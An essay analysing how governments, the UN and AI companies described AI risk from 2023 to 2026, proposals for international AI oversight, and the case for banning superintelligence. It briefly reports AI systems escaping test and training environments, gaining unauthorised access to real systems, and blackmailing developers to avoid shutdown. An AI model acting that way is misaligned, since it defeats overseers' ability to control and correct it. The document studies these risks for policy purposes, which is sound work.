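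At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Guterres said that AI could have very "serious consequences" for global peace, according to Reuters' *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*. He also mentioned existential risks, but attributed that warning to AI's creators.

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments said substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from problems of control when AI does not follow human intentions. They did not mention extinction, although Sunak had mentioned it a week before the summit.

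At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU wrote of "severe risks". Their examples included a model that helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon and one that evades human oversight.

The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 was milder still. It dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and energy use, and the main danger it named was to the reliability of information. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. Removing the alarming words did not persuade every major government to sign, and Britain might have been more willing to sign a stronger text.

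### Five meanings of one word

In ordinary diplomacy, an existential threat is usually a danger to the survival of a state. Israeli governments, for instance, have long used the phrase for Iran's nuclear programme. When politicians and officials apply it to AI, they use it in at least five other or wider senses.

The narrowest meaning of "existential" is extinction. Guterres meant this in June 2023, since he was describing a statement about extinction. A month later, Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, more directly told the Security Council that there was a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind". His remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

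Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, used "existential" mainly to refer to loss of control. In *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), his opening statement to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, he said that he shared the fear of people inside the industry that advanced AI might become "an existential risk to humanity". His two examples of AI that was already too powerful were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to stop them turning it off. According to Global Issues' *AI* (2026), a UN News report of the speech, Türk feared the technology could become impossible to control without binding rules and independent oversight.

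Türk's office interpreted the phrase more broadly. It told journalists that the risks included disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems, according to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. People could recover from most such disruptions, so few would be existential in Bostrom's or Ord's sense. Türk did not explain how an escaped system would go from its first break-in to endangering all of humanity, so it is unclear from his speech which of these outcomes he had in mind.

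In February, at the AI Impact Summit in India, Türk had warned instead that AI without guardrails could deepen inequality, amplify bias and cause real-world harm, according to *UN rights chief* (Sharma, 2026). The most likely reason for the change is that AI agents broke out of their test environments in a series of incidents that summer, since he used such an escape as an example. He kept his earlier concerns, though, and the September speech also covered AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

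A third meaning is misuse in war. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a press summary of the Security Council's September 2025 debate, reports speakers' warnings that the misuse or weaponisation of AI "could also pose an existential threat to humanity", especially in the military sphere. This danger differs from Türk's because someone can start a war with a weapon that obeys its orders perfectly.

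It is unclear who gave that warning. The UN's press officers attributed it to "speakers" in general. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, a later account, attributed a similar warning to Guterres. But the UN summary quotes Guterres as saying "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", which was part of his argument that people must make every decision to use force. The only speaker whom the summary directly quotes using "existential" is the American representative, who called "so-called 'existential risks'" an ideological fixation, along with social equity and "climate catastrophism". He said that such fixations endangered progress.

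Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, used the word in its fourth sense, a threat to a nation or its way of life. In a London speech on the first day of the Bletchley summit, she asked whether a flood of AI disinformation was not "existential for democracy", and whether a faulty algorithm that takes away an elderly man's health insurance was not existential for him. Harris deliberately stretched the word to cover threats to a political system or a single patient because she wanted governments to treat present harms as seriously as future ones.

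In its fifth meaning, "existential" only adds emphasis. On 16 September 2026 Guterres named "three existential threats" to reporters: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities (Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly*, 2026). He raised all three again in his address to the General Assembly six days later. At a summit in Astana in 2024 he had named only two, climate change and the negative impacts of the AI boom, UN News reported.

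Inequality fits the scholarly definitions least well of the three. It could count if it became so extreme and permanent that most people lost any prospect of a good life, which would be close to the lasting tyranny that Bostrom and Ord include. But Guterres's September remark described inequality that is deepening now and did not suggest that it could never be reversed, so "existential" reads more naturally there as a label for the three gravest problems on his agenda. He may still have had permanent inequality in mind, because he had warned in July that imbalances of power could become "hard-wired into technology".

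That July warning comes from a speech in which Guterres never said "existential". He was opening the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* quotes him as saying that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed" and that people alive today might be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which humans and machines coexist. Both remarks are about permanent loss, so they are closer to Ord's concept than the list of three threats is. How often a leader says "existential" is therefore a poor measure of how much that leader worries about a permanent catastrophe.

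### The Call for Control, the Security Council and the Paris declaration

By September 2026, AI was a standard subject at the UN. That month, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On 21 September, the day before that debate opened, 22 leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and prime minister signing for Finland. None of the Security Council's permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) was among the first signatories, though other leaders could still sign.

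The leaders wrote that the rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". They wanted AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. They called for companies to be required to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

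Von der Leyen was one of the 22 who signed the Call. In 2023 she had quoted experts' warning of extinction to the European Parliament, and three years later she signed a text about "serious risks". She agreed on the Call's wording with 21 other people, so the milder phrase doesn't show that she had become less worried.

Two days later the Security Council met to discuss AI and international security, with France in the chair. Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei said that AI, managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes both. Neither man used "existential" or "extinction" in these remarks, although both had signed the 2023 statement. Amodei's phrase is about as grave as those words and easier to understand. Altman's also covers a future in which people survive but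 no longer decide what happens to them.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named three dangers, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists as "catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems". *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also told the Council that AI companies themselves admit to catastrophic risks. His list is useful because each danger needs a different response. For example, a ban on AI-designed germs would not stop a company or government from using obedient AI to take power.

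The European ministers spoke in general terms about disaster. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were warning that preventing a global disaster could not be left to companies. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added. He went further than most politicians had in 2023, when they usually reported the experts' fears without endorsing them. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to the atom and to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

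Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any new structure of global governance and said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development. He was arguing about what to do, whereas his colleague had attacked the worry itself a year earlier by referring to "so-called" existential risks.

The last major text of the year was the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) of 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it initially, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil-society organisations, including Bengio's research group LawZero. All these governments except France had already signed the Call for Control.

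The signatories first called AI an unprecedented driver of progress, but they described its risks more precisely than the leaders had in September. They committed to a common framework for testing frontier models, with particular attention to "dangerous misuse" in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework would also cover risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Heads of government had signed a text that used the researchers' term "misalignment".

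| Date | Text | Who agreed to it | Main words for the danger | Human control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Researchers and executives, as individuals | "Risk of extinction" | Not mentioned |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Problems of control and alignment with human intent |
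| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | "Severe risks" | Models that evade oversight |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Risks to information | Not mentioned |
| September 2026 | Call for Control | 22 leaders at launch | "Serious risks" | AI must remain under human control |
| November 2026 | Paris declaration | Six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups at launch | "Dangerous misuse" | "Loss of control" |

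Governments used milder adjectives after 2023, but their descriptions of how AI might go wrong did not follow the same trend. They wrote about control at Bletchley and Seoul, dropped the subject in Paris in 2025 and returned to it in 2026. The Paris declaration of 2026 sounds less alarming than the Bletchley Declaration but gives developers a better idea of what to test for. A search for only the word "catastrophic" would miss this greater detail.

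### "Control" in Chinese and Russian statements

Chinese officials also prefer the word "control". At the Council's first AI meeting in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In late 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called safety and control a "bottom-line requirement" and wrote that AI must stay under human control at all times.

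In July 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping said in his keynote speech at the opening ceremony of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI is "always under human control" (Xi, 2026). He did not use the word "existential" or describe what would happen if those measures failed.

Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, believes that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech, she explains that Chinese officials have long used a related word, "controllable", to refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati reads "loss of control" as the danger that AI systems will misbehave, and notes that Xi also distinguished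 secondary risks from "inherent" ones, which may refer to flaws in the models themselves. She still doubts that the speech shows concern about misalignment as Western safety researchers understand it. The day before the speech, an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal had suggested a wider idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives a more practical explanation in the same collection. When Chinese models were well behind American ones, officials in Beijing saw existential risk as less imminent and less material than some Western researchers did. As Chinese models approached the frontier, leaders had more reason to show foreign audiences that they shared the concern. Lu leaves open whether the change is sincere or opportunistic.

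Chinese scientists are more direct than Chinese officials. MIRI reports that Andrew Yao, one of the country's best-known computer scientists, has called for attention to "existential risks" from AI. Yao and Yi Zeng, who warned the Council of extinction, both help lead China's AI safety institute. There is a similar contrast in the West, where researchers and executives signed a statement about extinction and governments then agreed on the word "catastrophic".

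MIRI presents Xi's speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. That is a fair inference from the phrase "forestall loss of control", but Xi's sentence is about improving safeguards. Immediately after insisting on human control, Xi said countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, probably referring to American restrictions on technology exports. MIRI leaves this out, so a negotiator who read only its excerpt could overestimate how closely China and the United States agree.

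Russia uses the word "control" for yet another purpose. Alexander Lepkin, its deputy ambassador, told the Council in September 2026 that reducing the risks of AI begins with human control, but that each state should decide on the controls for itself (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua). When Altman spoke of losing control, he meant that AI might take it from people in general. Lepkin was also concerned with which people would have it, and wanted national governments to keep making that decision. Nearly everyone in the debate can now accept the word "control", partly because, like "existential", it has several meanings.

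### Why governments sign milder words

The reasons for the milder wording must mostly be inferred from what states have said in public. The simplest is that a joint text needs everyone's consent. An American delegation whose government mocked "so-called 'existential risks'" in 2025 could hardly endorse the phrase a year later. Lepkin told the Council that any dialogue on AI must rest on consensus, which in practice would let one reluctant state remove a word. The Stimson Center, a think tank, remarked after the 2025 debate that AI technologies "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form". General words such as "serious" are quicker to agree on and do not go out of date.

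But the need for consensus cannot fully explain the wording. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of the Call for Control or the November declaration, so the drafters did not need wording that either could accept, though they may have hoped both would join later. They also had to satisfy the governments that did sign, some of which care at least as much about getting access to AI as about its risks. The Call for Control advocated stronger oversight that would not leave some countries further behind in sharing AI's benefits.

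The state of the evidence probably matters too. The leaders behind the Call cited past events in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. A government can confirm that such a break-in happened, but it cannot confirm a forecast of extinction in the same way. The leaders attributed their warning about the future to "leading scientists and executives", much as Guterres and von der Leyen had done in 2023. Attributing a warning to others lets a politician repeat its strongest version without having to defend it.

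Legal mandate is another reason, especially at the Security Council. The UN Charter makes the Council responsible for international peace and security, and Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) observes that the Council has only recently begun to consider how AI affects them. An accident at a private company, with no hostile state involved, does not clearly fall within that mandate. According to the Center on International Cooperation, French diplomats dealt with this in 2026 by arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Weapons are a familiar subject for the Council, so an argument about them gives it a clearer right to act than one about humanity's long-term potential.

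Türk had more freedom because the High Commissioner speaks for his own office and does not have to clear each sentence with member states. The Secretary-General has the same freedom at a press conference, which helps explain why some of the strongest language at the UN comes from its officials.

Governments sometimes sign texts that contain the word "existential". In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, UN members declared that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but they did not say that AI was one of them. The 2022 American law that mentions human extinction places no requirements on AI developers, and the Statement on AI Risk committed nobody to anything. These three cases suggest that signatories accept "existential" or "extinction" most readily when the text does not require any particular company or government to act.

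That would make sense politically. If 22 leaders had written that frontier AI might end humanity, voters could reasonably have asked why they wanted only to "explore creating" an institution. "Serious risks" fits better with requests for testing and incident reports.

The milder wording also lets governments with very different fears sign the same text. A government worried about a cyberattack on its hospitals and one worried about human extinction can both support testing and incident reports. They would find it harder to agree if the proposed institution convened them because a model had crossed a capability threshold. The first might ask for better security before release, while the second might want the developer to stop.

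## The case for an international authority over the most powerful AI

Some people who fear that AI could end humanity still want companies to build superintelligence, provided that an international body supervises the work. They argue that no government can protect its citizens by regulating only its own companies, because a failure in one country could harm people everywhere. Strict rules in one country might also let developers elsewhere take the lead. An authority that held every leading developer to the same standard would remove the advantage of neglecting safety, and the world could still get the medicines and economic growth that superintelligence might bring.

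OpenAI published an early version of this argument in May 2023. It has since asked for stricter limits on AI but no longer asks for an international authority to enforce them.

### OpenAI's 2023 proposal

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed coordinating the leading developers as a first step and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how much AI capability "at the frontier" grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. The idea of a limit goes back to an earlier OpenAI essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which suggested that the most advanced efforts might at some point limit the growth of the computation used to create new models.

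A cap on computation is looser than a cap on capability, because engineers keep getting more capability out of the same computation. According to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen about 40-fold a year. If training costs fell that fast, a model that cost $1 billion to train one year would cost $25 million the next, and a developer could obey a cap on computation while its models improved rapidly. A cap on capability avoids this problem but requires an agreed way to measure capability, which the 2023 proposal did not include.

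The second step was an authority like the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes. It would supervise any project above a set level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. OpenAI wanted the authority to be able to:

- inspect AI systems;
- require audits;
- test whether developers comply with safety standards;
- restrict how widely developers deploy a system, and set levels of security.

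OpenAI thought that tracking computing and energy use could make such an authority workable. It wanted work to start before a treaty was in place. Companies could first adopt some of the future agency's requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into practice.

The list of powers does not mention stopping a training run, though it ends with "etc." and so may be incomplete. Most of the powers concern systems that developers have already built, but a system can cause trouble during training, as happened in September 2026 when an OpenAI agent escaped its training environment. The annual cap on capability might have covered such cases if the authority could enforce it.

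The third step was research on how to make a superintelligence safe, which OpenAI described as an open question. The authority would need an answer because its inspectors must have a standard to check a developer's work against. If nobody knows what makes a superintelligence safe, they would have to refuse every system or approve some without good grounds.

OpenAI also considered and rejected stopping development altogether. It argued that because the benefits were enormous, the cost of building superintelligence was falling and the number of developers was rising, stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. An international authority would face some of the same difficulty, since it would also have to discover secret projects. Supporters can reply that developers would have less reason to hide their work from inspectors who might approve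 it than they would under a ban.

### Two uses of "existential risk"

OpenAI used the phrase "existential risk" twice in the essay, first to justify the authority. OpenAI wrote that because of this risk, "we can't just be reactive". A reactive approach relies on writing better rules after something goes wrong, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe.

OpenAI wanted the international authority to concentrate on existential risk and leave other issues, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries. It also wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, because it considered the risks of the systems of 2023 comparable to those of other internet technologies.

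A narrow remit makes agreement easier. China and the United States are unlikely to agree on what a chatbot may say about politics, but neither government wants to lose control of its own AI systems.

The authority's remit would depend on how "existential risk" is defined. If the term means only extinction, inspectors could look for signs that AI systems are misaligned or are helping people make weapons. If it also includes permanent tyranny, they would have to ask who controls the most powerful systems and what a government plans to do with them. Few states would let foreign inspectors ask that. The wider definition therefore gives more reason to create the authority but makes it harder for governments to accept.

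### How OpenAI's position changed

By November 2025 OpenAI was describing the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". It no longer used the word "existential" or proposed an international agency. Instead, it said the leading developers should agree on shared safety principles, which it compared to building codes and fire standards. If superintelligence arrived faster than society could adapt, OpenAI expected that typical regulation would achieve little and that it would probably need to work closely with the executive branches of several governments and with agencies such as their AI safety institutes.

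OpenAI raised the possibility that the whole field might slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces more capable AI. The company became more definite about this after the break-in at Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems, and compatible international standards for "when and how development should slow or stop".

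Six days later OpenAI said it was working with other companies on a standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the companies were exploring a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, proposes that the United States lead the development of international standards, working with the safety institutes of ten other countries. The standards could cover how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. But *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as writing that these "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease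 review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to adopt them. In 2023 OpenAI had objected to licences only for weaker models, which implied that it would accept them for the strongest.

Altman took these ideas to the Security Council two days later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman called for rapid incident reports, secure channels for sharing warnings, and common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. If the catastrophe is extinction, a 0.1% risk amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people.

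He also said that companies should train a model only if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. A strong case can leave some doubt, so this standard is more permissive than a rule against any risk, which would forbid training a model that could conceivably escape. OpenAI ended its September pause eight days after Altman spoke, so it presumably means to follow the more permissive standard.

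On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

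OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But OpenAI's first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure directly.

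Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the post's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since a limit that loosens as safety methods improve is not permanent. It could still restrain a company for years if someone independent judged the safeguards. But as Constantin notes, OpenAI did not say who would check, where the first limit should be, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

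By late 2026, OpenAI had dropped the authority it described in some detail in 2023, and was saying a good deal about when development should stop, which it had said little about before. One could read the later proposals as early stages of the original plan, since voluntary standards and a national law fit its first two stages, action by companies and then by countries. But international standards that any government may ignore fall short of the third stage, an international authority.

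American politics may explain part of the change. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. OpenAI could hardly ask the same government to lead in creating a global regulator. But the company has not ruled out international bodies altogether. It writes in *Our principles* that it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and international agencies to solve serious safety problems before going further.

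### What Amodei, Bengio and The Elders want

Amodei made three proposals to the Security Council, according to Xinhua. He wanted narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that let states evaluate what frontier models can do and verify that others are keeping their commitments. Finally, he wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying governments of incidents that affect global security.

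The testing standards and incident reports closely resemble Altman's, but the ban would forbid something outright. An international convention has prohibited biological weapons since the 1970s, but it has no inspectors, so a new agreement on AI would add most if it included the verification Amodei also proposed. Neither executive asked for a body that could halt a company's work.

They also disagreed about the main dangers. Of the three on Bengio's list, Altman named loss of control and concentration of power, while Amodei named loss of control and misuse. Altman's standards would do little about the concentration of power, because a company could pass every test of human oversight and still become more powerful than most governments.

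Bengio's remedy was stronger than either man's. He called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc. Licensing would require a developer to get permission before it acts, whereas under OpenAI's international standards it could go ahead unless its own government had made them binding. Bengio told the Council that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the risks. If he is right, a strict licensing body would have to start by refusing the most dangerous projects, which would amount to a temporary ban.

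He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. This last request resembles OpenAI's third step from 2023, except that governments would help direct the research.

Outside the industry, some of the earliest calls for an international body came from The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. In 2023 they warned that uncontrolled AI could be so catastrophic that companies must not regulate themselves and governments must not be as permissive as they had been with the internet. OpenAI had argued for light regulation of its existing models by comparing their risks to those of internet technologies.

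After the 2024 Seoul summit, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and a member of The Elders, complained that its commitments were still voluntary. She called ungoverned AI "an existential risk to humanity" and repeated the group's call for an international AI safety body.

Robinson returned to the subject with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Their examples show that governments can cooperate against a shared danger, but the institutions have very different powers. Nuclear inspectors visit sites and measure materials, whereas the World Health Organization relies heavily on governments to report their own outbreaks. Üzümcü's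 former organisation has a stronger mandate than either, because it enforces a treaty that bans an entire class of weapons while still allowing industry to use many of the same chemicals.

Robinson and Bengio both signed a declaration, published by The Elders, that AI safety must include social, political and economic effects and that the United Nations has an essential role. That remit is almost the opposite of the narrow one OpenAI wanted. A broad remit could cover slow changes that an agency looking only for extinction risks would miss, such as people handing more of their decisions to machines. But it would also give governments many more subjects to disagree about.

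### Inspectors, laboratories, panels and shareholders

Supporters of international control have borrowed from several existing institutions, which do different jobs.

| Model | What it would do | Danger it addresses best | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the IAEA | Check developers against common rules | Careless development and weak security | Who owns the AI and profits from it |
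| Joint research project, like CERN | Build the most powerful AI for many countries together | A race, and control by one company or country | Rival projects outside it |
| Scientific panel, like the IPCC | Assess the evidence for governments | Disagreement about how serious the risks are | Anything that needs the power to act |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Let people and governments worldwide buy shares in AI companies | Rivalry between countries, and exclusion from the benefits | Misalignment, which depends on regulation by the host government |

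The scientific panel is the easiest to create, and the UN already has one for AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research so that governments can negotiate from the same evidence, but it cannot make countries cut emissions. An AI panel could likewise help an inspectorate choose its thresholds, but it could not stop a company from crossing them.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a joint project of its member states. In 2023, OpenAI suggested a similar arrangement for AI, in which governments would set up a project for existing efforts to join. This would end the race among the project's members because they would all be working on the same system. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that such a project is practical. One run by the United Nations, for example, might draw staff from nearly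 200 countries and would struggle to keep its research secret. CERN avoids this problem because it publishes its results, but publishing would be dangerous if the results explained how to build a superintelligence.

Bostrom would rather adapt existing companies. Under his proposal, called open global investment, one or more companies would develop AGI under a government's safety rules, and people, charities and governments around the world could buy shares. A single country might own up to 20%. The host government could still block unsafe products or shut down development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. Bostrom also suggests spreading the company's data centres across several countries, so that other governments could seize them as a last resort if the host broke its promises.

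The main benefit would be political, because a foreign government that shared in the profits and had some say in decisions would have less reason to start a rival project or sabotage the leading one. Bostrom admits that share ownership is very unequal, but says an American government project would be more unequal because it would exclude the other 95.8% of the world's population. On the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, the government project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal stake, while global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

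Both figures are close to complete inequality. Owning shares also doesn't necessarily bring control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others, perhaps for founders, carry 1,000. If one share in a hundred carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the owner of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says voting rights should ideally be widely distributed too, but his plan would not guarantee it.

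He prefers this model partly because it could begin at once. He argues that an agency like the IAEA might take years or decades to set up, and would probably still have trouble with enforcement, agility and technical competence. He is open to such an agency, since international inspectors could later supervise companies with shareholders from many countries.

### Would the leading companies benefit?

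All the systems OpenAI was selling in 2023 fell below the threshold it proposed, so the authority would not have regulated its existing business. New companies trying to catch up would later have had to pay for audits and security that established companies could afford more easily. Established companies would also have had the most experience to offer when officials wrote the standards. At the Security Council, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face warned of an "asymmetry" between a few companies and everyone else, Xinhua reports. He wanted more open-source AI to spread control more widely. Delangue has a commercial interest in this, because his company's business depends on people sharing models.

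A cap on progress could help the leader as well. Suppose one company scores 100 on some measure of capability, its rival scores 50, and each may improve by 20% a year. If both improve at that rate, they will score 120 and 60 a year later, and the gap will have grown from 50 to 60. The rival cannot catch up while the leader keeps improving at the permitted rate. OpenAI's 2023 proposal avoided this result by capping growth "at the frontier", so companies further behind could have moved faster. The thresholds OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would favour rivals even more, because the leader would have to wait at each threshold while others caught up, unless it was the first to show that its safeguards worked.

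Lehane replies that a high threshold spares start-ups and places the burden on the few companies that can bear it. He adds that these companies now largely set their own safety rules, so public standards and independent verification would reduce their power. Altman told the Council that standards should not lock in the current leaders. A low threshold would be harder on small companies. Bengio and The Elders do not sell frontier models, and they want stricter controls than OpenAI does.

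None of this guarantees that the rules will be fair. A self-regulatory body designed by the three leading companies would invite the most suspicion, because the companies could choose the threshold and the tests.

### Would supervision slow the race?

Developers could satisfy inspectors and still compete to build superintelligence first. OpenAI calls a slower approach "pacing the frontier". Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes this as joint action by the leading developers, together with government measures to change their incentives and help them coordinate. ABC News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within a week of their first calls for pacing.

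Stanciuc reports that Bengio told the Council the race was "not a law of nature" but a result of the companies' own choices. The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and Bengio said that they can.

Altman partly agreed. He said at the same meeting that OpenAI was not locked in a race and had slowed down on its own before. But in November, Constantin writes, OpenAI argued that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind, and said its 11-day pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Both statements could be true if a company can stop for a few weeks, but not a few years, without falling too far behind.

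Supporters of an authority reply that common thresholds would change what companies compete over. If no developer may pass a threshold until it has shown that its safeguards work, a company gains little by reaching the threshold first with an unsafe system, and its quickest way forward is to solve the safety problem. For this to work, the threshold has to be set below the level at which systems become dangerous, and every serious competitor has to accept it.

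Competition makes the second condition hard to meet. Bostrom points out that when several companies are developing AGI, one may refuse to build a harmful product, and another may build it instead and take the profits. He sees this as a reason to have one company, or very few. But a single developer, whether a company or a joint project of governments, would hold the concentrated power that Altman and Bengio warned about. An authority over several developers would spread power more widely, but it would have to police the competition between them.

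Speed is a further problem for the inspectors. Bostrom expects that officials could not draft new rules in time if AI began to improve itself very quickly. He compares this to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field have to use their own judgement. He suggests that a national government place officials inside the company. An international authority that did the same would need inspectors who could order a halt within hours, and governments would have to agree to this in advance.

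## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban superintelligence. They argue that nobody knows how to build it safely and nobody could undo a failure, so international inspectors would have no sound basis for approving any project. Most would still allow AI that diagnoses disease or speeds up science. They disagree about how long a ban should last and how early in development it should take effect.

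By September 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament had drafted bills to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to growing fear that powerful systems could escape human control. The argument for a ban is older than that summer's AI escapes and does not depend on them.

### MIRI's argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) gives one of the most detailed versions. Its main claims, slightly reworded, are:

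1. AI can far exceed human abilities, and may do so soon.
2. A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. Governments can avert catastrophe if their response is aggressive enough.

MIRI would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. It expects AI to pass quickly through the human level, as it did in the board game Go, where AI went within about a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the human birth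 canal limited how large a brain could evolve. Running a poor method faster only produces wrong answers sooner, but an AI that was good at AI research could also improve the method.

The second claim does not require AI to be conscious or have feelings. A chess program pursues a goal in the relevant sense because it keeps finding moves that lead towards a win whatever its opponent does. Companies want AI that can complete projects lasting weeks or months, and a system that can work around every obstacle for that long behaves as though it wants the result.

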